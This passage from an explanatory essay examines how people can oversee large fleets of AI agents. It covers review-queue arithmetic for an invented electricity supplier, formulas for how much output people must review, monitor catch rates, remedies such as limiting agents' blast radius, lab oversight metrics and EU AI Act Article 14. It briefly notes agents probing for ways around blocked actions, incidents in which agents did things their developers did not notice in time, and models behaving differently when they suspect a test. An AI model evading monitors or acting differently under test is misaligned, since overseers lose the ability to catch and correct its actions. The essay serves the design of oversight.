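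The supplier can avoid this by making each agent wait until somebody has judged its flagged action. With thirty cases an hour at six minutes each, only three of the 1,000 agents would be waiting on average. The supplier has to pause the agent as well as block the action, though. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, that most monitors that block actions block them one at a time, so an agent can keep looking for a way around the block.

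Real responses can take far longer than six minutes. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Most of the delay came after the monitor had flagged the problem, so a faster monitor would have saved little time.

A surge would make the wait far longer. If a faulty price list caused every agent to produce one case at once, four people who could together handle 18 extra cases an hour would need 56 hours to clear them, and their other decisions would also be late. Pistillo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an incident produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. Clearing them at that rate would take nearly two years. The staff would presumably work faster, and somebody might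 notice that all the flags had one cause, but a company would still benefit from a rule that pauses the agents when the queue reaches a set length.

### Where the numbers would come from

The supplier could learn the number of flags by running the checks for a week, and the catch rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many get through. The share of actions that are harmful is much harder to measure. People would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen actions to have a good chance of finding a single harmful one, which would take 25,000 hours at 12 actions an hour. The supplier will probably have to rely on complaints and incidents, which include only the harm that somebody noticed.

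Research can't yet supply a figure such as 12 cases an hour. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. The figure should therefore come from timing the supplier's own staff on the kind of cases they will really get.

### How much must people review?

A different approach starts from the quality a company wants and works back to the amount of review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a formula for this. Let σ be the share of outputs that the agents get right on their own, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and k the share of outputs that people review. The quality that customers receive is then

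σ + k(1 − σ)c

because reviewers see a fraction k of the errors and fix a fraction c of those. For this to reach a target p, people must review at least

k = (p − σ) ÷ ((1 − σ)c)

In Azevedo's example, agents get 55% of outputs right, reviewers catch 65% of errors, and the target is 80% right. The formula gives 0.25 ÷ 0.2925, so people must review at least 85% of outputs. If the target were 85% right, k, the share of outputs reviewed, would have to be greater than one. Even reviewing every output would not be enough, and the company would need better agents or better reviewers.

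The formula assumes that reviewers are no more likely to pick a wrong output than a right one. With a perfect alarm that flagged every error, people in the same example would need to review only 38% of outputs. The difference is much larger when harm is rare. Without an alarm, cutting the electricity supplier's harmful actions from ten in a million to one in a million would take 6,250 reviewers on duty, judging all 60,000 actions an hour and catching 90% of errors. The two imperfect checks and four people cut the rate to about two in a million, provided that the people make no mistakes and the agents wait for them.

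Azevedo also warns that review can hide how often an agent is wrong, which he calls masking. If an agent is right two times in three and a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent needs less supervision, but if the review stops, quality falls back to 67%. Azevedo recommends keeping separate records of the agent's original output and the corrected output, and basing decisions about autonomy on the original output.

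His evidence comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so the arithmetic is better supported than the larger theory around it. In that theory, tasks that agents almost always get right receive little oversight, since reviewers would rarely find errors. The theory treats all errors as equally bad, so while this rule makes sense for spelling mistakes, it would be a poor one for disconnections, even if agents got 99,999 in 100,000 of them right.

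### What to do about a shortfall

If too much harm gets through or the queue is too long, the supplier has six main remedies. The best reason to try them in roughly the following order is that some depend more than others on somebody noticing a problem in time.

Limiting what agents can do comes first, because it works even when nobody is watching. If two-thirds of the harmful actions are wrongful disconnections, and the supplier takes away the agents' power to disconnect, a harmful action gets past the checks every 26 hours instead of every nine. Staff then have to do the disconnections themselves, which is manageable if there are a few dozen a day. The supplier could also split the agents into 20 groups of 50 that can't write to one another's files, so that a mistake in a shared note reaches 50 agents at most. Anthropic calls the damage an agent could do its "blast radius", and contrasts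 limiting it through the agent's surroundings with asking a person to approve each step. Limits don't suit every model, however. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release.

Making actions reversible is nearly as good. If a credit doesn't reach the customer's bank until the next day, the supplier has a day to catch a wrong one. If a meter only sends a warning for the first 24 hours, the family has time to call. Somebody still has to notice the mistake, but it can be the customer, and it can take longer than six minutes. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to roll actions back themselves. Letters and emails remain a problem because they can't be taken back once a customer has read them.

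The next remedy is to make results checkable, as Lean did for the proof. The supplier can't do this for a whole account, but it can for parts of one. A program can check that the credits add up and that no bill charges for more electricity than the meter recorded. Such checks take little computing power, so they can run on every action, and their accuracy doesn't decline with repetition. This remedy ranks below the first two because a result can pass the check even if the agent used an unacceptable method, such as the borrowed password at the insurer. For the same reason, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs isn't enough and that oversight has to take place while agents work.

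Better automatic checks can help a great deal. If each caught 99% of harmful actions instead of 90%, one harmful action would get past them every three and a half days. But the supplier would know the catch rate only from planted errors, which may be easier to spot than real ones. Better checks also cost money, and so do the records they need. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a bank that logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use when its agents take on new clients. Storing and processing all these records soon becomes too expensive to be practical, and some of the data belongs to other companies that don't share it.

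If the supplier doubled its staff from four to eight and changed nothing else, just as many harmful actions would get past the checks, because those actions never reach the staff. To use the extra people, it would have to send them more of the flags. At the extreme, it could drop the second check and have people judge all 300 flags an hour. That would take 32 people, eight times the current staff, and would roughly halve the misses, to one every 17 hours. Adding people is the right remedy when cases wait too long or when tired reviewers make mistakes.

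Running fewer agents comes last because it reduces the work done. With 500 agents, two people would be enough and a harmful action would get past the checks every 18 hours, but the supplier would get only half as much done, and most harm per customer served would stay the same. Harm that arises between agents would fall per customer, because halving the number of agents leaves only about a quarter as many pairs.

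Running fewer agents is also the only remedy that works within minutes. Better checks take months to build, and new staff take weeks to train. In this example, each reviewer on duty can support 320 agents, so if two of the four are off sick, the supplier should run no more than 640 that day. Reid and colleagues propose making this a rule. The company sets a maximum load for each reviewer based on how risky the cases are, and when the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without such a rule, overloaded reviewers will probably approve cases faster.

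### How AI companies measure their own oversight

Some real deployments are far larger than the electricity supplier's. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Automatic filters then narrow these down, and people review around 50 of them.

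| | Electricity supplier (invented) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work | 1,000 | about 30,000 |
| Flags a week | 50,400 | about 100,000 |
| Cases people judge each week | 5,040 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that reach a person | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 |

The two columns count slightly different things, since a transcript can contain many actions, and Anthropic's agents write code while the supplier's agents deal with the public. A low share doesn't prove that oversight is poor, because if the filters are excellent, 50 cases might include everything that matters. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because the company wrote that it hadn't extensively evaluated either the repeated summarising or the human review at the end of the process. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person, and OpenAI lists standards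 for the reliability of human reviewers as future work.

Anthropic began to publish regular measures of this kind in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does itself, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company published its methods so that other developers could use them, days after its chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had already proposed measures to track, among other things, whether oversight of AI research can keep up as it accelerates.

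Counts of flags and reviews show how busy an oversight system is. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report two measures of whether it works. The first is the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past every monitor and every person. For the electricity supplier, that share would still be 27% if human review, like every other stage, caught 90% of the flaws that reached it. The second is the time from an agent's action to a completed fix, split into the wait for a flag, the wait for a person and the time the person takes. In OpenAI's incident, this split would have shown at once that the person's work was the slow part.

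Other industries already test people on cases with known answers. American medical laboratories must process samples whose contents the inspectors know and the staff don't, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably make oversight look better than it is, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A measured failure rate of 27% should therefore be read as a minimum.

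### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do, but it doesn't require any of these numbers. It sets a headcount only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 14 becomes enforceable in December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026, which was the date before the postponement. Many large groups of agents, including most that write software, won't fall under Article 14.

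A covered company will have to show that its overseers could have intervened. According to Janssen, this depends on whether a particular person had the authority to stop the action and a usable amount of time before it took effect. Ordinary logs don't show this, because they typically record that the action happened, when it happened, and that the rules allowed it. The electricity supplier would also need to record who was on duty, what they were allowed to stop, when the case reached them, and when the disconnection went through. If the disconnection went through before the case reached them, no human could have intervened, whatever the company's policy. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts can settle such questions from different kinds of records, but hasn't reported any results.

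### Should there be a limit on the number of agents?

Davenport argues that a person can keep agents in check only in small groups, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that neither one person nor a team could keep track of everything a larger group does. He would therefore outlaw large swarms. He cites the Hugging Face break-in and several similar incidents with OpenAI's agents, which do show that large groups can do things their developers neither intended nor noticed in time.

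He doesn't explain where the number ten comes from, and it doesn't fit his own reason for it. If each agent takes an action a minute, someone with ten agents has six seconds for each action, too little to judge a disconnection. A person who wants to follow everything could oversee only one or two agents. With automatic checks and limits on what the agents can do, one person may manage hundreds, and the Fermat run suggests that even a thousand is fine for some tasks. A legal limit on numbers would also be easy to get around, because a company could run 100 separate groups of ten, or make each agent ten times faster. Its one real advantage is that an inspector can count agents much more easily than measure how well someone oversees them.

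Telukunta and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They accept that unaided people can't oversee large groups of agents, and conclude that companies should build systems to help them. They also suggest giving agents an error budget, an idea from the engineers who keep large websites running. Suppose the electricity supplier tolerates one harmful action in a million. Its agents take 1.44 million actions a day, so the daily budget is 1.44 harmful actions. While the budget lasts, the agents may work freely. As it runs out, they need more approvals, and when it is gone, the supplier stops giving them new freedoms.

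At the rate in the example, the agents would use up a day's budget in under 13 hours. But the supplier can count only the harm it discovers against the budget. If it discovers one in five of the harmful actions that get past its checks, it will count about one every two days, conclude that it is well within budget, and give its agents more freedom. An error budget therefore needs regular audits of randomly chosen actions, or another way to find what the checks miss.

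Telukunta and colleagues describe another difficulty, the "zero-touch deployment paradox": the easier a company makes it to launch new agents, the sooner it will have more than its oversight can handle. They conclude that companies should fund deployment and oversight together. Someone who shares Davenport's pessimism could reply that companies will tend to fund deployment and put off oversight, because launching agents brings in money at once, whereas oversight mostly prevents losses that nobody sees.

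Legal scholars have questioned whether human oversight can do what the law expects of it when agents work at machine speed. Anthropic makes the related point that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Gardhouse and colleagues' worry that oversight can defeat the purpose of using agents doesn't apply to the electricity supplier, because holding back three agents in a thousand loses very little of their work. The loss is small only because the checks send people one action in 2,000. If people had to approve every action, the supplier would lose nearly all of the agents' work.

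The fear that an overseer will become a "liability sponge" is harder to answer. If the supplier's agents cut off an occupied home and neither check stops them, the four people on duty never get a chance to approve or reject the decision. They could still be blamed for it, because their names are on the rota that the company shows to the regulator. If responsibility should follow control, it belongs with whoever decided what the agents may do without asking and how many mistakes the checks are allowed to miss.
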